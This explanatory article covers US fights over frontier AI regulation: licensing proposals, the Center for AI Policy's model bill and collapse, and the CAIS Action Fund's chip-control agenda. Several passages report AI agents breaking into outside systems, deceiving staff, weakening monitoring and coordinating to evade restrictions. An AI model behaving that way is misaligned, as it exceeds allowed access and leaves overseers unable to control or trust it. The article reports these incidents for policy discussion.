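# Strict or light-touch AI regulation: the advocacy groups and their fights in US policy

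## What is the dispute about?

Since 2023, groups in the United States have fought over whether the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models should have to obey binding safety rules. Advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund have asked for licences, compulsory audits or enforceable standards. Venture investors, trade associations, free-market think tanks and the Trump administration have mostly wanted few rules, set by the federal government rather than by each state. Congress had passed no binding safety law for these models by early December 2026. California, New York and Illinois had passed such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and much of the fight is now over whether state laws like these should survive.

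### The models and the harms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write text, program and operate other software, while older AI systems typically did one job, such as reading X-rays. Developers train a frontier model by running vast amounts of data through a program that adjusts its own internal numbers until its outputs improve. The most capable models have generally needed the most computation, so lawmakers often define a frontier model by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

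A threshold of this kind lets a company work out before training whether the law will cover a model, but it becomes outdated as development methods change. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with over 100 contributing experts, found that developers increasingly improve models after the initial training, or by giving them more computing power when they are used. SB 53 counts computation for later fine-tuning towards its total, but not computation during use. The California legislature evidently expected this problem, because it told a state agency to review the definition every year.

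The dispute stems from the harms AI could cause, including cyberattacks and biological attacks. Models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real programs. Criminals and groups linked to states already use such tools, but so do defenders, and nobody yet knows which side gains more. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It is still hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials protects the public.

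The remaining harm, loss of control, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but their evidence stopped at December 2025 and the judgement is now out of date. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside computer systems without permission, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In October OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to deceive staff and had weakened the company's monitoring. OpenAI could still pause the training of its most capable models, so this fell well short of loss of control. But people who fear loss of control had predicted this kind of behaviour.

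Legislators call these harms catastrophic risks, and each law defines the term in its own way. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control. Harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

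Bias, lost jobs and harm to children are the subjects of separate disputes, with their own campaigners and laws. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's settlement that month over teenagers on social media, under which the company will pay up to $17.1 billion. California's No Robo Bosses Act stops employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. Neither the settlement nor the act depends on how capable a model is. In politics, however, these subjects overlap. An NBC exit poll in November 2026 found that AI and data centres were a major consideration for more than half of voters. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) interpret this result in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* as a mandate to address AI policy. The poll question combined AI and data centres, so the result cannot show how many of those voters were thinking about biological weapons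 and how many about their electricity bills.

### From pledges to bans

Some laws already apply to AI developers, and the dispute is over what to add. In October 2026, for example, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, used its existing powers to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents.

The weakest addition is a voluntary pledge. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord under which the companies would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee read the results. Trump called it "morally binding", but the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company that breaks such a pledge risks little beyond embarrassment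 unless another law applies.

A transparency rule makes disclosure compulsory. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. No official approves the model, but the developer must follow its published plan, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. The statute lists the topics the plan must address but lets the developer set the acceptable level of risk, so a company can limit its obligations by promising less. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as a milder successor to SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

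Independent audits address the obvious weakness of disclosure, which is that the company is reporting on itself. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would require them nationally, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier version of that bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passage. The September accord also includes an outside auditor, but the company can stop the audits, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make them mandatory.

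A duty of care regulates conduct rather than procedure. The developer must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and someone else decides afterwards whether the steps were reasonable. Senate negotiators were drafting such a duty in September 2026, according to a Reuters account from four unnamed sources relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). No text was public at that point. The usual consequence of breaching a duty is liability, which lets people who suffer harm sue for damages. A House Democrat's draft of October 2026 would make such suits against AI developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability leaves the developer free to release a model and pay later if it causes harm, which is a weak remedy if the damage exceeds what any company could pay.

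Some proposals would therefore let the government stop a release. Their strength depends on who must go to court. Under the Senate plan, the government could block a model, and the company could then challenge the decision before a federal judge. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026, the Commerce Department would have to ask a court to block the model, and could do so only over "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on about the scale that SB 53 uses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The word "imminent" could exclude a model that might help somebody build a weapon next year. Anthropic has since said that it will reconsider the thresholds.

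Under a licensing system, developers can't release a model until the government approves it, whereas if the government only has the power to block releases, they can go ahead unless officials act. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would require federal approval before any advanced system could be deployed, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

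At the strictest end of the scale, the same bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules.

### Two regions, more than two camps

"Stringent" and "light-touch" describe ranges on this scale. Groups on the light-touch side prefer existing law and voluntary standards, and at most accept narrow national rules. Groups on the stringent side want government-enforced duties for developers of the most capable models. The two sides are closest on transparency requirements. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", while many safety advocates consider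 it the minimum they could accept.

Neither region belongs to a single political party. The FRONTIER Act has a Republican sponsor and Democratic cosponsors, and Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the participants into six groups: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. According to Gage, the AI Safety faction fears that the technology will cause a catastrophe, while the AI Populists mainly object to the people who control it. These two factions can support the same candidate but want different laws.

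The same proposal can look strict or light-touch depending on whether it is compared with current law or with another bill. Anthropic's draft would give the federal government a new power over releases, but it would also override SB 53. Safety advocates attacked it as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress.

### Floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can choose how far it goes. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states demand more. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require a higher wage. A federal ceiling stops states from going further. A House proposal of June 2026 would have put a ceiling on state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

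A federal rule's strictness is separate from whether it is a ceiling, meaning a limit that states cannot go beyond. Congress could pass a strict law that bars states from adding to it, or a weak one that lets them add more. It could also bar state rules without writing any of its own. States can likewise restrict local governments, as SB 53 does by overriding city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

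### What each kind of organisation may do

American tax and election law shapes how the groups fight. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can offer its donors a tax deduction, but the law restricts its political activity. It can publish research and educate the public without limit. Lobbying, which means pressing for or against particular legislation, can be only an insubstantial part of its work. A charity can instead opt for a fixed spending formula, which never allows more than $1 million a year for lobbying. A 501(c)(3) charity cannot support or oppose candidates.

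An advocacy nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) may lobby for its cause without limit. It may also spend money on elections, as long as this is not its primary activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction, and it usually does not have to name them publicly. Advocates for many causes therefore run two organisations, a charity for research and a sister "action fund" for lobbying. A trade association, under section 501(c)(6), can lobby and take part in elections with much the same freedom, but it exists to serve a line of business and is funded largely by its members' dues.

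A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums, including money from companies, on advertisements for or against candidates. It may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. But a 501(c)(4) nonprofit can donate to a super PAC, and the filing then lists the nonprofit rather than the people who funded it. Both sides of the AI dispute have built networks of super PACs and nonprofits. Gage lists separate committees for Democrats and Republicans in both the light-touch network, Leading the Future, and its safety-minded rival, which includes the nonprofit Public First Action.

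### Dates, 2023 to December 2026

- May 16, 2023: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggests to a Senate panel that the government license the most capable models.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that makes developers of the largest models report safety tests to the government.
- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
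- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- August 2025: Investors and technology executives launch Leading the Future.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on January 1, 2026.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, the state's frontier-model law.
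- June 4, 2026: House members propose a three-year preemption of state AI laws.
- July 23, 2026: House members introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- August 24, 2026: A Democratic congressman seeks to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.
- September 12, 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for the industry to slow down, and Altman agrees.
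- September 23, 2026: Sanders and Casar announce their bill to ban superintelligence.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and AI executives sign the voluntary accord.
- October 16, 2026: Politico publishes Anthropic's draft bill.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win majorities in both chambers of Congress.
- December 1, 2026: Senate Democrats keep Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

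## What did the Center for AI Policy propose, and why did it close?

The Center for AI Policy spent two years asking Congress to license frontier AI. In 2024 its staff published a complete bill that would have required developers to get federal permits to train and release the most capable models. They rewrote it around private audits in 2025. The bill had no congressional sponsor when it came out. The group ran out of money and closed in 2025.

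### How a small group lobbied Congress

Four volunteers with no political experience started the group in June 2023. Thomas Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher, ran it at first, and Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer with a background in product safety cases, drafted its legislation. Much of the founding team left soon after the group made its first professional hires that winter, and Green-Lowe became executive director. In a May 2025 funding appeal, he put the average staff at about six full-time positions. The staff reached its peak of ten only in January 2025.

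The group was a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, so it could lobby without limit. Its founders wanted to put bill text in front of Congress at once, while many other organisations worried about AI catastrophe were doing research and building credibility to use later. In the discussion under the launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring* (2023), Larsen acknowledged that some senior people in the field were pessimistic about the project. They feared it would clash with other groups' work, make political mistakes or turn AI into a partisan issue.

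Green-Lowe concentrated on Congress because its decisions last. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, as Trump did with Biden's, and federal law can override state law, but Congress rarely repeals its own laws. The group registered its first lobbyist in December 2023 and ended with two, who had to cover 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees. They met staffers for half an hour at a time. To reach staffers who had never heard of it, the group held panels on subjects such as AI and music or AI and education. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks.

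Green-Lowe asked for compulsory audits, though he thought the danger might justify a global moratorium on superintelligence research, which he wrote would probably protect people better. Staffers responded to talk of a ban with "blank stares", he wrote, while talk of audits led to invitations to return. In July 2024, with an election shortening the congressional calendar, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) made smaller requests for cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection.

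### The 2024 model law

The Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 was a model law, a draft that members of Congress could adopt in whole or in part. In the center's announcement, *Release* (2024), Green-Lowe argued that private companies lack the incentives to deal fully with the risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the draft section by section in *RTFB* (2024), and supported most of its aims but disputed many of its details.

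The law would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a head appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. To compete with AI companies for staff, the agency could pay 150% of normal base salaries for many posts.

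Each AI system would fall into one of four tiers. A system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would start as "low-concern", and its developer would have no duties. At 10^24 operations it would become "medium-concern", and the developer would have to register the training plan and test the system every month. A system would be "high-concern" if it had at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or if it was at or very near the frontier. Its developer would need permits. The agency would have 12 months to define the top tier, "extremely high-concern", and 30 months to write rules for deploying those systems.

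The 10^24 figure is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and Mowshowitz thought it was too low. Crossing it would have required registration and testing, but would not alone have required a permit. Whether a system needed a permit depended on what it could do or how close it came to the best systems. A developer can't avoid that kind of requirement by training more efficiently, but it also can't be sure in advance whether its model will need a permit.

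### One developer's path through the permits

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to train a general-purpose model well behind the best available, using 5 × 10^24 operations, and expects it to be classed as medium-concern. Before training, Larkfield registers who will do the work, the most computation it will use, the model's purpose and the location of the machines. The draft bill also asked at this stage for the model's final benchmark scores, which could not be known before training. Larkfield then tests the model monthly. In the fourth month, the model scores 80% on one of the benchmarks listed in the bill. Larkfield must report the result and stop training, because the model is now high-concern.

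To continue, Larkfield needs four kinds of permit: for hardware, for training, for possessing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for deployment. The hardware permit covers a specific set of machines, so a substantial expansion requires a new application. Larkfield has to show how it will check its customers' identities and protect the machines from hackers and theft.

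The training application requires more. Larkfield must state the greatest capabilities it intends the model to have, explain why they would be safe, and provide a theory that predicts how they will develop. It must also set a computing budget and a schedule, plan how it would halt training if the model did not develop as predicted, and explain how it would keep the model from escaping during training. Larkfield will find the prediction difficult, because its own model has just surprised it.

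The agency picks three judges at random and gives them private technical evaluators for support. The judges have 60 days to decide on an application, which they score on factors such as the company's insurance plans, incident reporting system, resources and reputation. They can refuse it, ask for revisions, or approve it with conditions such as an outside audit or a cap on computation.

Larkfield gets the permit, finishes training and applies to keep the weights, showing how it will protect them from thieves and people without permits. Its deployment application must then include evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning it reliably behaves as its developers intend. Larkfield must also show that it can trace the model's use, monitor it and shut it down. The judges consider whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, copy itself to other computers or speed up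 AI research. A permit covers one version of the model and one set of users, and a substantial change to either requires another permit.

If the judges refuse, Larkfield can appeal to a standing board, which may review the whole case from scratch, and then to the courts. By then it has paid for a model that it can't sell. Mowshowitz objected that the appeals would give a company several chances to overturn a refusal, even though the law is meant to prevent wrong approvals. Another reader, Jules Robins, was less concerned, because an official inside the agency would have standing to contest decisions as too lax.

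Continuing to train a model after an application was refused would be a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without applying would be a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz noticed that, perversely, a company unsure of approval would face less punishment if it never applied.

Makers of specialised systems could avoid most of this through a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples included self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection and image generators. Mowshowitz accepted most of the list but thought the exemption should depend on a system's underlying abilities, because a developer can describe a dangerous system's purpose in harmless terms.

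### Chips, lawsuits and emergencies

The agency would also have tracked high-performance AI chips. The 2025 version of the proposal would have required wholesalers who sold at least 100 specialised chips in a quarter to report the sales, and the largest data centres to meet minimum security standards and identify their customers. Green-Lowe did not advocate a pause in AI development, but he wanted the government to be able to impose one. He wrote that the government had no list of the country's data centres and would need months to hire experts and agree on standards before it could order anyone to stop.

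A permit would not have protected a developer from lawsuits. The 2024 text combined a duty of care with strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was not careless, with an exception for honest error. Liability was "joint and several", so a victim could recover the full sum from any one of the companies responsible. A developer could not defend itself by showing that it had released the model openly or that nobody could have foreseen the model's misbehaviour. Mowshowitz thought this probably went too far. By 2025 the Center had limited private lawsuits to groups of people with at least $1 billion in tangible damages, while the federal government could sue on the public's behalf over major security risks.

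The emergency powers were broader still, allowing the president to declare an AI emergency for up to a year without Congress. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware, impose a general moratorium or take any other lawful step the agency thought necessary. Mowshowitz disliked states of emergency but asked what else critics would have a president do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat.

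Green-Lowe's defence was that improvisation would be worse. Officials with no clear authority might hesitate too long, or overreact and nationalise the whole industry over a marginal threat. Events in 2026 partly support him. In June the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the emerging system "de facto licensing". Officials had to use trade law for safety, which is the kind of improvisation he feared. But they did find a legal tool, so he was wrong to say the government had no authority to intervene.

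### The objections

Critics first attacked the proposal for covering too many models, and the group changed it in response. Its 2023 draft required a license for any model that met one of several tests for frontier AI, such as scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, or training on more than a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Commenters on the launch announcement pointed out that nearly every language model of the previous six months met the token test. More than 3,000 entries on a popular model-sharing site were based on Llama 2, which Meta let people download, and their makers would have needed the government's approval. Yet the group had said that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers.

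Larsen replied that the definition determined which models the government would have authority over, not which ones it would restrict. He conceded that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe. He had set the exam threshold just above Llama 2's score of 68.9% so that officials could refuse a model well before it reached a dangerous level. But he dropped the token test and began planning a tiered system in which developers in the lower tiers would report without needing a licence. The 2024 bill followed that plan.

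Another commenter raised a problem that redrafting could not fix. If training a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations today and training becomes twice as efficient each year, 10^24 operations would be enough after ten years, because ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. A fixed threshold would then miss dangerous models, while one lowered to match efficiency gains would eventually cover most people who work with generative AI. A further commenter predicted that an agency facing thousands of applications would either scrutinise them all and become hated, or approve them with little scrutiny.

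The group proposed letting the agency change the technical thresholds by regulation, which would keep the law current but let the agency decide whom the law covers. The bill also left most of the permit criteria to the agency, and Mowshowitz counted this broad discretion among the hard questions. Companies will satisfy the wording of requirements fixed by Congress and ignore their purpose, but officials who may use judgement can favour companies they like. Since the judges would score an applicant's reputation, Mowshowitz could imagine an administration denying a permit to Elon Musk or shutting out newcomers. Random panels and conflict-of-interest rules would make favouritism harder, but Larkfield would still have to spend its money before knowing what would pass.

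Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank on the light-touch side, called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had ever read. He pointed to its rulemaking section, which let the agency put an urgent rule into force without the usual waiting period for Congress to review it. If Congress struck down a rule, the agency could issue it again after changing one important threshold or consequence by 20%. Courts could weaken or set aside a rule that tightened the definitions only if there was clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Mowshowitz defended the provision on urgent rules, was uneasy about the limits on courts, and agreed with Chilson that the power to reissue rules should be removed. Congress could delete all three provisions and still have a licensing system,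 so they are objections to the bill's drafting more than to the idea of licensing.

The bill's basic idea was a problem for open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. The bill required judges to weigh the benefits of openness and prohibited any automatic refusal. But the criteria for deployment included tracing use, preventing dangerous modifications and shutting the model down if necessary, and a developer can do none of this once other people have copies. Mowshowitz counted five of eight criteria that an open model would fail outright. He supported the bill but concluded that an open high-concern model would have to be illegal, which the text did not say. People who value open models had good reason to read it the same way.

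Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. Supporters of licensing often point out that the federal government already approves drugs before sale. This shows that Congress can regulate a product sold across state lines, but it doesn't address Duffield's free speech objection, because a drug isn't speech. His objection holds only if courts treat training or releasing a model as a form of expression.

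In April 2025 the group rewrote the bill, partly to win over Republicans. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) based permits on independent private audits, and Green-Lowe described a small government office that would check the audits and block a deployment if they fell short. He argued that the legal requirement would strengthen the auditors. Companies that hired outside evaluators voluntarily often gave them a preview version and little time, and the evaluators could not insist on more. The new version reduced the bureaucracy that Chilson had attacked, but Duffield's objection still applied because the government could stop a release.

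### What the group could show for its work

By May 2025 the group had counted 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events and 46 press appearances. Green-Lowe wrote that his staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. That looks like an overestimate, because 406 meetings over just under two years is about 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 members.

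Three offices accepted the group's edits to their draft bills, including one that would have increased the powers of a safety office. Green-Lowe kept the offices' names private, as Washington custom requires, and none of the bills passed, so outsiders can't judge how much the edits mattered. The group also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to AI chief executives about their voluntary security commitments, in language that Green-Lowe thought echoed the group's candidate survey. This suggests that staffers took the group seriously, but the group couldn't point to any law it had changed.

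Green-Lowe considered the model law his group's most important document, because nobody else had written out a comprehensive scheme. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had published a one-page framework in 2023 but no bill. A group of senators led by Mitt Romney produced a bill in December 2024, but it dealt with the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction, not with systems that escape their developers' control.

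### Why the money ran out

In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that raising a new employee's annual salary took him about an hour, while finding the employee took 80 hours. In 2025 the group's funding fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 in cash and needed $133,000 a month. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and six other funders had given it nothing that year. They told Green-Lowe that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety, or that third parties had advised against funding the group, but none of them offered him a specific criticism.

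Green-Lowe thought that the AI safety movement spent too little on advocacy and too much on research. He estimated that it employed three governance researchers for every advocate, and a former colleague put advocacy's share of AI safety funding below 3%. Tax law makes this worse, because many foundations can't give to a 501(c)(4). But the same funders, with the same preferences and under the same tax law, had been generous a year earlier. A general preference for research therefore explains why the group had so little to fall back on, but not why it collapsed suddenly.

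The group's own mistakes probably explain part of it. The former colleague at first blamed the funders, then gave more weight to internal failures after talking to people who knew the funding world. The group had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two founding team members left early. Most of this happened well before 2025, but news of it may have spread slowly among a small circle of donors. That would fit Green-Lowe's impression that the group's reputation had "quietly plummeted" without anyone telling him why.

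After Trump took office in January 2025, donors who doubted that Washington would act also had an obvious reason to drop a group that worked only on Congress. A government relations specialist who knew Green-Lowe suggested that press coverage tying AI safety groups to their donors had made federal work riskier for those donors, but did not know whether it had affected these funding decisions. Another supporter suspected that some funders were influenced by their investments in AI companies, but the evidence for this is thin, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded the group.

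The funders gave no detailed reasons, so how much each factor contributed to the closure can only be guessed. Most likely, donors became more selective about funding federal advocacy just as they were hearing doubts about this group. Their caution did not last. By 2026, both sides of the dispute had networks of super PACs and nonprofits.

Green-Lowe wanted his bill ready for a disaster or a near miss because he did not expect Congress to pass it sooner. The Dodd-Frank banking law had followed the financial crisis of 2008 in the same way. He believed that Congress had been frightened enough to act in spring 2023, but that safety advocates had no bill to offer. When AI companies disclosed in September 2026 that their models had broken into outside computer systems, the Center for AI Policy no longer existed. The bill that Sanders and Casar announced that month required federal approval for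 advanced systems, but it also included a ban on superintelligence, which Green-Lowe had found staffers unwilling to discuss.

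## What do the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and its allies ask for?

After the Center for AI Policy closed, other groups kept campaigning for binding rules, with bigger coalitions and less detailed proposals. In September 2026 twenty organisations asked the Senate for safety standards that the government writes and enforces, compulsory independent evaluations, and a federal law that lets states go further. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of them, although it had focused much of its public effort since early 2025 on the smuggling of AI chips to China.

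### Chips and national security

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the 501(c)(4) sister organization of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks founded. In 2023 the research group published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Washington, the Action Fund instead says its purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect the country from AI-related national security threats.

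The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's lobbying registration took effect in September 2023, three months before the Center for AI Policy registered its first lobbyist. The fund cosponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. In November 2026, the fund's *Action Fund Team* page listed one person, executive director Varun Krovi. He is a former Capitol Hill chief of staff, and the fund credits him with a key role in shaping the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories.

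Chips dominate the fund's own agenda too. In March 2025 it advised the Trump administration on the government's AI Action Plan. *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* summarises the advice, which drew on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The fund wanted to license exports of advanced chips and make the chips' location verifiable, to keep them from anyone who might misuse them. It also wanted better intelligence on foreign AI projects, and offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from the riskiest projects. Its other requests were faster chip production at home and easier immigration for AI specialists.

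The plan would have placed little burden on American developers. Its licences would have covered exported chips, whereas the Center for AI Policy wanted licences for models. Frontier developers' main new duty would have been to report more to the government. The fund also suggested that the AI Safety Institute, the federal office that tests models, might concentrate on enforcing export controls, which would probably have meant less testing.

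Three of the six statements that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund posted between March 2025 and March 2026 promoted the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location verification for AI chips. In endorsing the bill, the fund cited an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, had reached China illicitly in 2024. It praised three Republicans and two Democrats for advancing the bill, and said that verification needed no kill switch, backdoor or change to the hardware. The fund's general policy is stricter than the bill. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* supports building geofencing into chips to make them unusable in unauthorised countries, which is in effect a kill switch. The fund also wants a registry of cutting-edge chips.

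Chip controls appeal to members of both parties who want to slow China, and they are also somewhat useful for safety. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that a government that knows where the chips are can work out who is able to train one. It would need to know this whether it wanted to enforce a treaty or win an AI race. But checking whether chips have gone abroad does nothing about models that American companies train at home, and the models that broke into outside computer systems in 2026 came from American companies.

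The fund's list of priorities was vague about what those companies should do. It included "robust measures" against national security risks, protection for whistleblowers, and a requirement that providers of advanced models report on their customers. The fund had also joined a campaign by a Republican and a Democratic senator to make American science ten times faster by 2030, as it announced in *Joining the ASAP Coalition*. The charge that safety groups simply dislike technology therefore doesn't fit the fund well.

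Other groups that favor strict regulation also lobbied on chips at the same time. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the end of 2025, lists seven bills, including the Chip Security Act, a chatbot bill and a bill on AI's effect on jobs. It does not list the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that would have required federal testing of frontier models.

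### The letter to the Senate

The priorities changed after the summer of 2026. On September 10, people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were working on an AI safety bill. The resignation of an Anthropic researcher had largely prompted the bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. On September 16, the twenty organisations and five individuals sent Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, a list of requests that they called the minimum they would expect from a federal law. Their letter is on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

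The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and its allies wanted the government, instead of the companies, to set binding safety standards. For example, a company's published plan might tolerate a model that gives a novice some help towards a biological weapon. The company would comply with California's SB 53 as long as it followed that plan. If the government set the standard, officials would decide how much help is too much, and a company whose model exceeded the limit would break the law.

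The signers' two main reasons were that companies had released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The second reason supports disclosure at least as much as it supports government standards. A better argument for standards is that the incidents happened even though SB 53 had required large developers to publish safety plans since January 2026. This shows that publishing plans is not enough to prevent such incidents, though it doesn't prove that officials would have written better plans.

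The signers did not name an agency, compute threshold or penalty, or say whether officials should be able to stop a release. Either licensing or a set of standards with fines would satisfy their request. This vagueness probably helped so many different groups agree, but it left the senators to make the hardest choices.

The letter's second demand was for mandatory independent evaluations of both AI development and finished models. The signers wanted more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. An inspection just before public release would have come too late to prevent an incident inside OpenAI. More than 1,000 AI agents there found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation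 to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

In an article that Encode, one of the signers, reposted, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that many of the most concerning risks come from how companies use models internally. She said extra barriers to release would only delay outside experts' access to the models. Evaluations during development would address her objection, but a simple release permit would not.

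The signers did not say who should choose and pay the evaluators, or what should happen when a model fails. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a critical report achieves little if nobody has to act on it. Design It For Us, a youth group that signed the letter, asks for more in *Tell Congress*, which calls for auditors embedded in the companies and regulators with authority to block dangerous models.

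The signers wanted federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, and they warned Congress against trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. For example, a new Illinois law, which takes effect in January 2027, makes it the first state to require third-party audits of AI systems. A federal law that required only disclosure and barred states from requiring more would override that requirement.

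The list of signers extends beyond the AI safety movement. It includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which work on consumer protection; Common Sense Media, which works on children and media; and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. All of them signed a letter that describes the risks from the most advanced systems as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential". The letter treats protections for children who use chatbots as a further measure that deserves attention, rather than as part of the minimum, so the child-safety groups endorsed a letter that puts another group's priority first. Signing takes little effort, and the letter doesn't show how hard each group would lobby for a bill that dealt only with frontier models.

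### What each ally adds

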